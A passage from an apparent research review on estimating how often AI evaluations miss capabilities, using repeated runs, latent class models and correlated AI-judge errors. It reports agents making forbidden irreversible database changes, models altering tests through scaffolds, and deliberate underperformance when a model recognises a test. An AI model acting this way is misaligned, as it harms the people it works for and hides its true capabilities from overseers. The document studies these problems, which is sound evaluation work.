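*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) measured how much a single run can miss. It introduced AgentRelBench, which repeats tasks in simulated business software and checks the database after each run. A run counts as damaging if the agent makes an irreversible change outside the scope of its task. One task involves a change that an advisory board must approve first. The experiments covered nine models and 2,128 runs.

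In the development pool, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage at least once in eight runs. On average, 80% of such a pair's runs were clean. Khurdi repeated the test on three models set aside for confirmation, and the average was 57.5%. Averaging over damaging runs instead of pairs would lower that to 49%. Only 5 pairs produced damage in the confirmation test, and the plan had required at least 8, so Khurdi treats the result as underpowered.

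No pair produced damage every time. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, four runs in a row have a slightly better than even chance of showing no damage, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

AgentRelBench measures damage rather than capability, and Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly frequent but not certain. The 80% therefore does not estimate how often capability evaluations miss something. It does show how little one run can reveal about behaviour that varies. It may also understate the problem for these tasks, because a pair that causes damage in one run out of 20 has a 66% chance of causing none in eight runs, and would then not be counted as a damage-producing pair.

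How quickly repetition helps also depends on how the chance of damage varies between pairs, not just on the average. If every pair had a 20% chance of damage per run, 14 runs would miss about 4% of the pairs. But if half the pairs had a 39% chance and the other half 1%, the average would still be 20%, and 14 runs would miss about 44%.

Evaluators can extrapolate beyond the runs they have made. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger batch. They found that queries a model usually refuses can occasionally produce a harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But both batches came from the same distribution,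 and an attacker with a better way of asking would draw queries from a different one.

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) gives a simpler calculation with the same limitation. If s defects have each appeared exactly once in n encounters, then s/n is, on average, at least the chance that the next encounter reveals a new defect. Suppose one scaffold has produced 500 working exploits, and 10 of them are of kinds seen only once. The evaluator can then expect at most about 2% of that scaffold's next exploits to be of a new kind, but another scaffold might produce many new kinds.

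Repetition therefore corrects chance misses but not weak elicitation. If a model refuses a prompt every time, or the command line never works, then p is zero and every run will fail, no matter how many there are. Worse, the runs will agree perfectly, which can look like evidence that the method is reliable.

Paina and colleagues' data show the effect in another model, Muse Spark 1.3. They ran it five times, and on average 63% of the bugs that one run reported also appeared in another. Treating two runs as independent captures would suggest that a run misses about 37% of bugs, but each run missed 84% of the known bugs, and all five together missed 73%. The 63% covers all reports, including some that were wrong. Findings that recurred were more likely to match known bugs, so the overlap among real bugs may have been even higher, which would make the estimated miss rate even lower.

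### When is a success not proof?

Everything so far has assumed that every success is genuine, and a few false ones can make both the estimate and the floor wrong. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, worked out the effect in a case where the true total was known. They used a text search to find places where one part of a huge computer-checked proof uses another, then compared the matches with the true list from the compiled files. Only 81.8% of the matches were real, and capture–recapture put the total at 1.22 times its true value. They show that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of genuine matches in the second list, and 1/0.818 is 1.22. False matches lengthen the second list without adding to the overlap, which raises the estimate.

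With two imperfect methods, the direction of the error depends on whether they share the false successes. The table shows the earlier example of 200 cases if 5 of the 46 successful cases lack the capability. The last two columns show the rates the evaluator would calculate, assuming independence, after removing the false successes.

| False successes | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 |
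| 5 that only B produced | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 5 that both produced | 0.24 | 0.46 |

If only B produced the false successes, the original estimate of A's miss rate is five times the true rate, because it counts A as missing capabilities that were never there. A's floor is also too high, and removing the false successes lowers it from 0.13 to 0.02. If both methods produced them, the original estimate is too low, because the false agreement makes the methods look more reliable than they are.

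Leaked answers are likely to cause errors that both methods share, because a model that saw the solution in training can reproduce it under either one. Paina and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by cutting off internet access and deleting the repositories' revision history. They also checked whether agents did better on bugs that maintainers had fixed earlier, because those fixes were more likely to be in the training data, and detected no difference. This check could not rule out a leak for three models without a published training cut-off.

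Cheating may affect only one method. For example, a scaffold that gives the model control of a computer may also let it alter the test, whereas plain prompting does not. Lucky guesses also produce false successes. On a question with four possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

Lenient graders can affect every method that uses them. Khurdi found 58 damaging runs on the task that required the advisory board's approval. In 21, the agent left the status of the change alone but altered something else. The underlying benchmark's automated checks passed all 21 because they tested only whether the agent had met the stated goal. An evaluator using those checks would wrongly credit the model with doing the task properly. Human-like judgement also has limits. When a panel of AI judges examined the bugs reported by coding agents,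 it accepted 89–95% of the reports from most models but only 64–73% from three others. A success rate that combines these models would have a different specificity for each.

False successes matter most for rare capabilities. Kaur calculates that a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by one over the method's false-positive probability, which assumes that a capable model always succeeds. If a capable model succeeds 60% of the time and an incapable model appears to succeed 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 60. Still, if only 1% of cases have the capability, only 38% of the successes are genuine.

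Evaluators can reduce the problem by checking each success by hand, which in the example means reading the transcripts for 46 cases. If reviewers still doubt two cases that only B found, excluding those two lowers the floor on A's false-negative rate from 0.13 to 0.09.

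## What happens to the estimate when all methods miss the same cases?

Counting overlaps and fitting a latent class model both assume that methods are conditionally independent, but medical tests are often conditionally dependent. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) describe several causes in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Severe disease is often easier to detect than mild disease, so tests tend to miss the same mildly ill patients. Tests that work by the same mechanism, such as two tests for one antibody, tend to both miss a patient who makes little of it. Uninfected people can also have something in common, such as another parasite, that causes false positives on several tests.

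AI evaluation methods are all more likely to miss a capability that the model barely has, just as medical tests are all more likely to miss a mild case of a disease. Methods that use the same prompt, tools or grader can also fail together, like tests for the same antibody. For example, if the command line is broken, every method that needs it returns a negative result. Evaluators may also all be unaware of the technique that brings out a capability, in which case plain prompting, scaffolding and expert red-teaming will all miss it.

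Deliberate underperformance can affect many methods at once. If a model does badly whenever it recognises a test, every method that relies on its cooperation may give the same result as it would for a model without the capability. The effect on the estimate depends on whether the model holds back at random or in the same cases every time. If it held back in a random quarter of runs, each method would miss the capability in more cases, but not the same ones, and the pattern of agreement between methods would reveal the higher miss rates. If it holds back in the same quarter of cases whatever the method, the methods all miss those cases and their agreement doesn't reveal it.

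### The same results from a different truth

In the three-method example, 3,000 of the 10,000 cases had the capability. Now suppose 4,000 have it, but 1,000 of these are in a shared blind spot, where each method returns positive at the same rate as it does for cases without the capability.

| Group | Cases | Method 1 positive | Method 2 positive | Method 3 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and detectable | 3,000 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
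| Capable, in the blind spot | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Not capable | 6,000 | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The methods err independently within each group. Take any combination of results, and write A for its probability among the detectable cases and B for its probability among cases without the capability. In the original example, its share of all cases was 0.3A + 0.7B. Now it is

0.3A + 0.1B + 0.6B

which is the same number. This holds for all eight combinations, so the expected data are identical to those of the original example.

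The exact solution therefore still gives a prevalence of 0.3 and false-negative rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. But method 1 now misses 40% of three quarters of the capable cases and 95% of the rest, so its true false-negative rate is

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.54

The true rates for methods 2 and 3 are 0.45 and 0.39. The number of capable cases that all three methods miss rises from 72 to 884, which is 22% of the 4,000.

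No goodness-of-fit test can detect that all the methods miss the same cases, because these tests compare the observed counts with the counts the fitted model predicts, and here the two agree perfectly. More cases would not help. Neither would more methods that also miss those cases, because the algebra is the same for any number of methods.

The blind spot could also be any size. Each row of this table produces the same data.

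| True prevalence | Share of capable cases in the blind spot | Method 1: false-negative rate | Method 2: false-negative rate | Method 3: false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last row, every case has the capability, so each method's false-negative rate is the share of cases it marked negative. The standard analysis always gives the top row, the most reassuring one.

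A method that can detect cases in the blind spot changes the data, but the latent class model treats its successes there as false alarms. Suppose method 4 finds 80% of all 4,000 capable cases, errs independently of the others and has a specificity of 0.95. It finds 800 of the 1,000 cases in the blind spot. The latent class model counts those cases as lacking the capability, so it estimates method 4's specificity at 0.84. The model still fits the data perfectly. The evaluator would conclude that method 4 raises the most false alarms, when it is the only method that finds the hidden cases. Reading the transcripts of the supposed false alarms would expose the mistake, since almost three quarters of them are real successes.

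### Blind spots that records revealed

In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, Spencer (2008) extends a 1988 result by J. S. Uebersax to show that this problem is quite general. If a latent class model puts some capable cases in the wrong hidden class, a method's true false-negative rate is a weighted average of how often it returns negative in the "capable" class and how often it does so in the other class. Any method that is better than chance returns negative more often in the other class, so its true rate can't be lower than the model's estimate. The same argument applies to false alarms, so the model makes the methods look at least as accurate as they are.

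The argument assumes that within a hidden class, a case's true state has no further effect on its results, which is exactly true of the shared blind spot.

Spencer compares the theory with a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau had asked them in three different ways about bad grades and checked their answers against the registrar's records.

| Question | False-negative rate in the latent class model | False-negative rate according to the records |
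|---|---|---|
| Did you ever get a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Did you ever get an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

A shared blind spot explains these figures almost perfectly. If a quarter of the graduates with a D or F answered every question like people without one, the true rates would be 26%, 59% and 25%. Perhaps those graduates had forgotten the grade or did not want to admit it, but either way, rewording the question did not help. The published rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had a D or F, but the latent class model would have estimated about 45%.

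Spencer's other comparison uses data from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* on 666 people who took three hearing tests. The latent class model estimated the false-negative rates at 16%, 24% and 10%, but a gold standard put them at 34%, 38% and 25%. Again, a blind spot containing slightly under a quarter of the impaired people would account for the difference. The model also greatly underestimated the false-positive rates, because all three tests wrongly classified more than a third of the people with normal hearing as impaired. These people outnumbered those in the blind spot, so the model overestimated the prevalence, at 54% instead of 42%.

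The inequality can fail if the analysis also uses other information about the cases. In Spencer's example of 271 US criminal trials, the latent class model included ratings of the strength of the evidence. It estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants they should have acquitted, and that judges would have convicted 37%. Leaving sampling error aside, Spencer calculates that the estimate for juries could be at most 0.3 percentage points too high, and the estimate for judges at most 18 points too high.

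### When only two methods are linked

A blind spot that every method shares is an extreme case. Often only two methods are alike, say because they use the same scaffold. Let c be the covariance of their results among capable cases, which would be zero if they erred independently. If method 3 errs independently of both, the exact solution for three tests overstates method 1's sensitivity by c/J₂ and method 2's by c/J₁, where J is Youden's index. This happens because a positive c has the same effect on the data as a blind spot that only methods 1 and 2 share. These formulas hold as long as the resulting rates are all between 0 and 1.

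The next table applies this to the original three-method example, in which the true prevalence is 0.3. Each row shows what an evaluator would estimate from unlimited data if they assumed independence.

| Link between methods 1 and 2 | Prevalence | Method 1: false-negative rate | Method 2: false-negative rate | Method 3: false-negative rate | Method 3: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true values) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
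| They share misses (c = 0.06) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Each tends to find what the other misses (c = −0.03) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| They share false alarms (covariance of 0.02 among cases without the capability) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The shared misses in the second row correspond to a correlation of only 0.27, yet they reduce the estimate for method 1 by a quarter. They also lower method 3's apparent specificity, for the same reason as with method 4 above.

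The last two rows show that dependence can also make false-negative rates look too high. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) notes that much of the literature considers only positive dependence, but that negative dependence is plausible when tests detect different subgroups of patients. Negative dependence might occur in AI evaluations if one method were good at bringing out knowledge of chemistry and another programming skill.

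Shared false alarms make the third method look worse. If methods 1 and 2 both credit a model with a capability because it saw leaked answers, method 3 appears to have missed that capability. Something similar may have happened with tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of five tests on 320 feverish patients in Thailand. Four looked for signs of infection in the blood serum, and the fifth was a bacterial culture, which the researchers assumed never gave false alarms. When they treated all the tests as independent, they estimated that the culture missed 39% of infections. The estimate fell to 26% when they allowed the four serum tests to share false alarms, and was 33% when they allowed shared misses as well.

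### Can the fit reveal the dependence?

In the melioidosis data, the independence model predicted that about 49 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 69 did. The model that allowed both kinds of dependence fitted best, though only slightly better than the models that allowed one kind.

Large simulations suggest that such checks are often unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same cases. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of prevalence, accuracy, sample size and strength of dependence. The independence model overstated the sensitivities of the two linked tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of datasets. The 95% intervals for these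 sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

With four tests, it is possible to check whether the model fits the data. Depending on the check, Okkaoglu and colleagues found signs of a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of datasets, but in only 42% to 59% of those with 500 patients. The checks were much worse at identifying which tests were linked. They flagged the linked pair, tests 1 and 2, in 10% to 12% of datasets and the unlinked pair, tests 3 and 4, in 50% to 65%.

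This happens because the independence model tends to match the pair of tests that agree most often. In one scenario, sharing misses raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The fitted model reproduced most of this increase by making both tests look more accurate, but it predicted 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4 when the true figure was 82%. An analyst who trusted the check would have added dependence between tests 3 and 4, where there was none. The checks did identify the right pair in some scenarios where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but the estimates in those scenarios were almost unbiased anyway.

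*Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that goodness-of-fit tests have too little power to detect harmful dependence at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies.

Extra hidden classes are just as hard to notice. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, studied rapid tests for leptospirosis, another bacterial infection, in Tanzania. They found that when patients fall into more than two hidden states but the researcher fits the usual two, a realistic mismatch can cause substantial bias that routine checks of fit do not reliably detect. The earlier example of modest and strong capabilities has the same problem. A two-class model fitted the results perfectly, but its estimated false-negative rate was less than half the true rate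 for all cases with at least a modest capability.

### Covariance terms

One way to correct the estimate is to include the covariance between two tests, c, in the model. For cases with the capability, the researcher adds c to the probability that both tests detect it and to the probability that both miss it, then subtracts c from each of the two probabilities that the tests disagree. A second covariance can adjust the probabilities for cases without the capability in the same way. The researcher needs to know which tests are linked, because there are rarely enough observed frequencies to estimate every possible link.

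| Tests | Free frequencies | Unknowns, assuming independence | Unknowns with every pairwise covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With three tests, researchers need outside information to estimate even one covariance. With four, they can estimate at most six of the twelve without it. Okkaoglu and colleagues say that researchers should ideally choose which covariances to include in advance, based on how the tests work. An AI evaluator could do this for two methods that share a scaffold or a grader, but would find it harder to anticipate a technique that nobody has discovered. Pairwise covariances also describe dependence between only two methods at a time, whereas refusals or deliberate underperformance could affect many methods together.

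### Random effects

The other common repair gives each case its own level of detectability, which affects several tests at once. In Keddie and colleagues' version, test j's sensitivity for case i is

Seᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αⱼ + βⱼsᵢ)))

where sᵢ is the case's detectability, αⱼ sets the test's sensitivity for a typical case, and βⱼ is how strongly the test depends on detectability. If every β is zero, the tests are independent. The model assumes that s follows a bell curve. With a typical sensitivity of 65% and β = 1, the middle half of cases have sensitivities between 48% and 78%.

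Keddie and colleagues tested this model on simulated data from 500 people, half of them infected. Four similar tests depended on detectability, and a fifth was independent of them. When the four tests shared misses, the 95% intervals from the independence model contained their true sensitivities 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the random-effects model. Coverage was even lower for the fifth test's specificity, which was within the independence model's interval in only 8% of simulations, because the model classified many of the test's correct positives as false positives.

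Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared misses even when dependence is uncertain, because doing so when there were none made the estimates at most 2% less precise. Allowing for shared false alarms as well was harder, and the software failed its numerical checks in 3% to 13% of simulations. They also found that wrongly assuming independence harmed the estimates much less than wrongly treating the fifth test as perfect.

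These results are encouraging, but in each scenario one of the fitted models had the same form as the process that generated the data. A researcher with real data does not know the right form. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates, and that with few tests, comparisons of fit may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one. Erosheva and Joutard name two influential forms in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*: random effects that follow a bell curve, and finite mixtures, which divide cases into a few groups, such as easy and hard.

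A simple example shows how two forms can fit equally well. Suppose every positive result is genuine, and three methods together find 900 capable cases. One method alone finds 300 of them, exactly two methods find another 300, and all three find the remaining 300. No method does better than the others, so each finds 600 cases. Here are two explanations:

- There are 1,000 capable cases. All three methods always find 200 of them, and each method has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other 800. On average, all three methods miss 100 cases, and each method's false-negative rate is 40%.
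- There are 1,200 capable cases, whose chances of detection are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, all three methods miss 300 cases, and each method's false-negative rate is 50%.

Both explanations predict the 900 visible cases exactly. Independence would give a false-negative rate of 37%, but it also predicts that about 418 cases would be found by exactly two methods, so the evaluator could reject it. That would not show which of the other two explanations is right. A fourth method of the same kind would help, because the explanation with 1,000 cases predicts that 300 cases would be found by exactly two of the four methods, and the explanation with 1,200 predicts 240. More methods would rule out more explanations, but others with different totals would still fit.

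### When a flexible model helps

In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025), Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues compared a model with a single random effect to a more flexible one that gives every pair of tests its own correlation. They simulated five tests on 300 or 3,000 people. In one scenario, the sensitivities were between 55% and 70%, and the correlations among diseased people ranged from 0.10 to 0.65. The table shows the sum of the typical errors for sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points. The ranges cover different priors.

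| Fitted model | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate correlations, with the best priors | 8.8–9.4 | 4.2–4.8 |
| Single random effect | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |
| Independence | 12.2 | 9.3 |

With more data, using a single random effect did worse than ignoring dependence. In the single-effect model, five parameters determine all ten correlations. The same parameters also help determine the sensitivities, so forcing the correlations into the wrong pattern can distort the sensitivities too.

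When the tests were independent, the flexible model with the best priors did about as well as the independence model. With 300 people, their errors were 8.7 and 8.8 points. But priors that forced every correlation to be positive raised the flexible model's error to between 12.1 and 14.0 points. Dependence mattered less when the tests were very sensitive, because they then found most of the diseased people anyway. With 300 people and sensitivities of 86% or more, the independence model did about as well as the best alternatives.

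Cerullo and colleagues also gave their statistical models fairly informative priors for the accuracy of one of the five tests. An AI evaluator would need similar outside knowledge about at least one method. A long record of successes with that method would not provide it, because successes don't show how often the method misses a capability.

Even fitting the flexible model would not reveal the shared blind spot in the three-method example. Methods 1 and 2 have a covariance of about 0.06 among the capable cases, but a model with zero covariance already fits the data perfectly. The evaluator therefore can't distinguish the true covariance from zero using these data, and has to get the size of the blind spot from another source, such as cases whose true state is known.

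## How strongly do the errors of AI evaluators coincide?

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure how often evaluators err on the same cases. Most such studies concern AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the judge had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer.

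On the main dataset, each of the nine judges got between 28% and 36% of the items wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of these answers were wrong, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Kohli expresses the dependence as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

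effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correction for clustered cases also applies to judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided the annotators most. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Shared difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, also explains little of the dependence. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates at each of three levels of difficulty, and their majority vote was right 94% of the time.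 The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between independent judges and the real panel, or 14% when Kohli used ten levels.

When the Dawid–Skene algorithm combined the votes, it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority. Across the three datasets and a fourth test on pairs of responses, neither the algorithm nor weighting the judges by their accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting, even though those accuracies were calculated from the true labels.

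In the simplest case, a correlation between errors translates directly into a biased false-negative rate. Suppose two equally sensitive methods never give false positives, and an evaluator checks each against the other's successes, as in capture–recapture. Then

estimated false-negative rate = true false-negative rate × (1 − φ)

where φ is the correlation between the two methods' misses among capable cases. If both methods miss 30% of capabilities and φ is 0.39, the evaluator will estimate that they miss 18%.

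### Better judges and different developers

The errors of more accurate judges are more strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

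The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, so adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models above. An evaluator who wants to estimate error rates might still prefer the mixed panel, because weak but independent methods make an estimate less precise, whereas correlated ones bias it.

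Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check online shops' product data and found a clear difference between judge pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. Other studies found a smaller difference or none.

| Study | Error correlation, same family or developer | Error correlation, different families or developers |
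|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a different type of judge may not reduce shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models also made nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors.

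Closely related versions of one model can make nearly the same judgments. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to mark the step at which a coding agent first went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, while the next closest pair agreed in 21. Shen and colleagues then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after each marked step, to see whether its chance of success fell there. For each of the two GPT-6 models, it did not fall at 30 of the 46 steps marked in failed runs, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

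The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice questions. It covers 71 models on one set of about 14,000 questions and 349 models on another of about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even unrelated ones. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that chose independently would agree more often than random choice predicts. The agreement rates also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens.

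Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges gave weaker models too much credit and stronger models too little, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer. An evaluator who uses an older model to grade a newer one could therefore miss the abilities that the older model lacks. More judges would not help if they got the same questions wrong.

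It may be possible to pick a more varied panel without knowing the right answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much better two models' responses to the same prompts compress together than apart, after allowing for their length and mix of characters. Pairs whose responses had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. When they chose five-model panels for diversity, the majority vote was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable panels. They attribute the modest gain partly to the 38 models differing little by this measure, even though they came from 20 providers.

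### Error rates or correlation?

Two evaluators can share errors because both are often wrong or because they go wrong in the same places. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and these errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

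p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess. Gorbett and colleagues applied this to the models' stated answers and to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it did not fall at all.

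Probes that look inside two different models shared fewer errors than the models' stated answers did, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues compared answers and probes after adjusting them to label claims "true" equally often. Two models' answers both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while two models' probes both accepted 9.1%. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been 9.3% for answers and 5.4% for probes, so the excess was similar, at 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points.

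Capability evaluators ask a slightly different question, which is whether a probe and a behavioural test of the same model fail on the same cases. In a relevant check, Gorbett and colleagues took the half of the claims that each model was most confident about, and compared how well its probe and its stated confidence separated true claims from false ones. The probe did better for all 15 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the difference was small on several other datasets. A probe can therefore add information where a model is often confidently wrong, though recognising a true statement is very different from carrying out a task.

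The same data show that some Dawid–Skene estimates are too low. Two models cannot share more errors than either of them makes, so if their rate of shared errors exceeds the lower of their two estimated error rates, that estimate must be too low. For the stated answers, this happened in 132 of 379 comparisons between pairs of models across four datasets, including 51 of the 78 comparisons on film reviews. The check catches only severe underestimates, so the estimates may be wrong in more comparisons than these.

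### Four evaluators of the same agents

Judges that read the same text might be expected to share errors. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared evaluators that use different information. In 2,160 episodes, an AI agent handled a simulated customer's request to an airline or a shop, and four evaluators scored each episode:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final state of the database with a reference answer.
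- A language-model judge reads the transcript.
- A second judge, the same model, also receives the company's policy.
- A rule-based check asks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise.

The benchmark's scoring agreed with the first judge on 56.2% of episodes and with the rule-based check on 76.1%. The judge and the rule-based check agreed on 78.2%. When the judge scored the same episodes twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its disagreement with the benchmark was not random. The judge passed 92.3% of the episodes that the benchmark failed.

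Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of the episodes. In 11, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The benchmark and the rule-based check marked all 11 as failures, but both judges passed them all. Human labellers found 53 episodes, including those 11, in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule-based check wrongly passed 29 of the 53, mostly episodes in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The benchmark passed 13.

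Im's results can also be used to test whether agreement between the evaluators would have revealed their error rates. If the second judge is left out, the published shares give the approximate number of episodes for each combination of the three remaining results. These counts are enough to apply the exact solution from the three-method example. The table compares that solution with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. A false negative here is a correctly handled request that the evaluator marked as a failure.

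| Evaluator | False-negative rate, human labels | False-negative rate, from agreement | False-positive rate, human labels | False-positive rate, from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Judge | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Rule-based check | 0.03 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

(The solution puts the rule-based check's sensitivity slightly above 1, which the table shows as a false-negative rate of zero.)

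According to the human labels, the agent handled 57% of the requests correctly, but the solution gives 71%. The judge and the rule-based check both pass many of the same bad episodes, so the solution counts these episodes as good and treats the benchmark's rejections of them as misses. This makes the benchmark's estimated false-negative rate somewhat too high, though 120 labels are too few to estimate the true rate very precisely. The errors in the false-positive rates are much larger. The human labels are not a perfect reference either, since the two annotators initially disagreed about some aspect of 62 of the 120 episodes.

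GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, passed six of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy document in its prompt and none with it. But adding the document also raised its false-negative rate on the 55 episodes that people considered fully correct, from 20% (11 episodes) to 73% (40 episodes).

### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Zhang and Martinez's correction for a judge that tends to repeat its own mistakes is the most direct attempt to recover known error rates from correlated verdicts. The usual latent class model gives every positive case the same chance of a positive rating. Their beta-binomial model gives each case its own chance and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For positive cases, the distribution is

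Beta(Se × s, (1 − Se) × s), with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The judge's chance of detecting a positive case varies from case to case. The average chance is the judge's sensitivity, Se, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same case. For negative cases, the false-positive rate replaces Se. When ρ is close to 0, nearly all positive cases have the same chance of being detected, as in the usual model. When ρ is close to 1, the judge gives almost every case the same verdict each time. If the sensitivity is 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, ten ratings will all miss 1.3% of the positive cases, whereas ten independent ratings would all miss one in ten billion.

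Zhang and Martinez tested the model on simulated data with a false-positive rate of 0.15 and a false-negative rate of 0.10. Each simulation had 250 cases, with ten ratings per case.

| Correlation between ratings (ρ) | Average estimate of the total, assuming independence | Average estimate, beta-binomial | Beta-binomial 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
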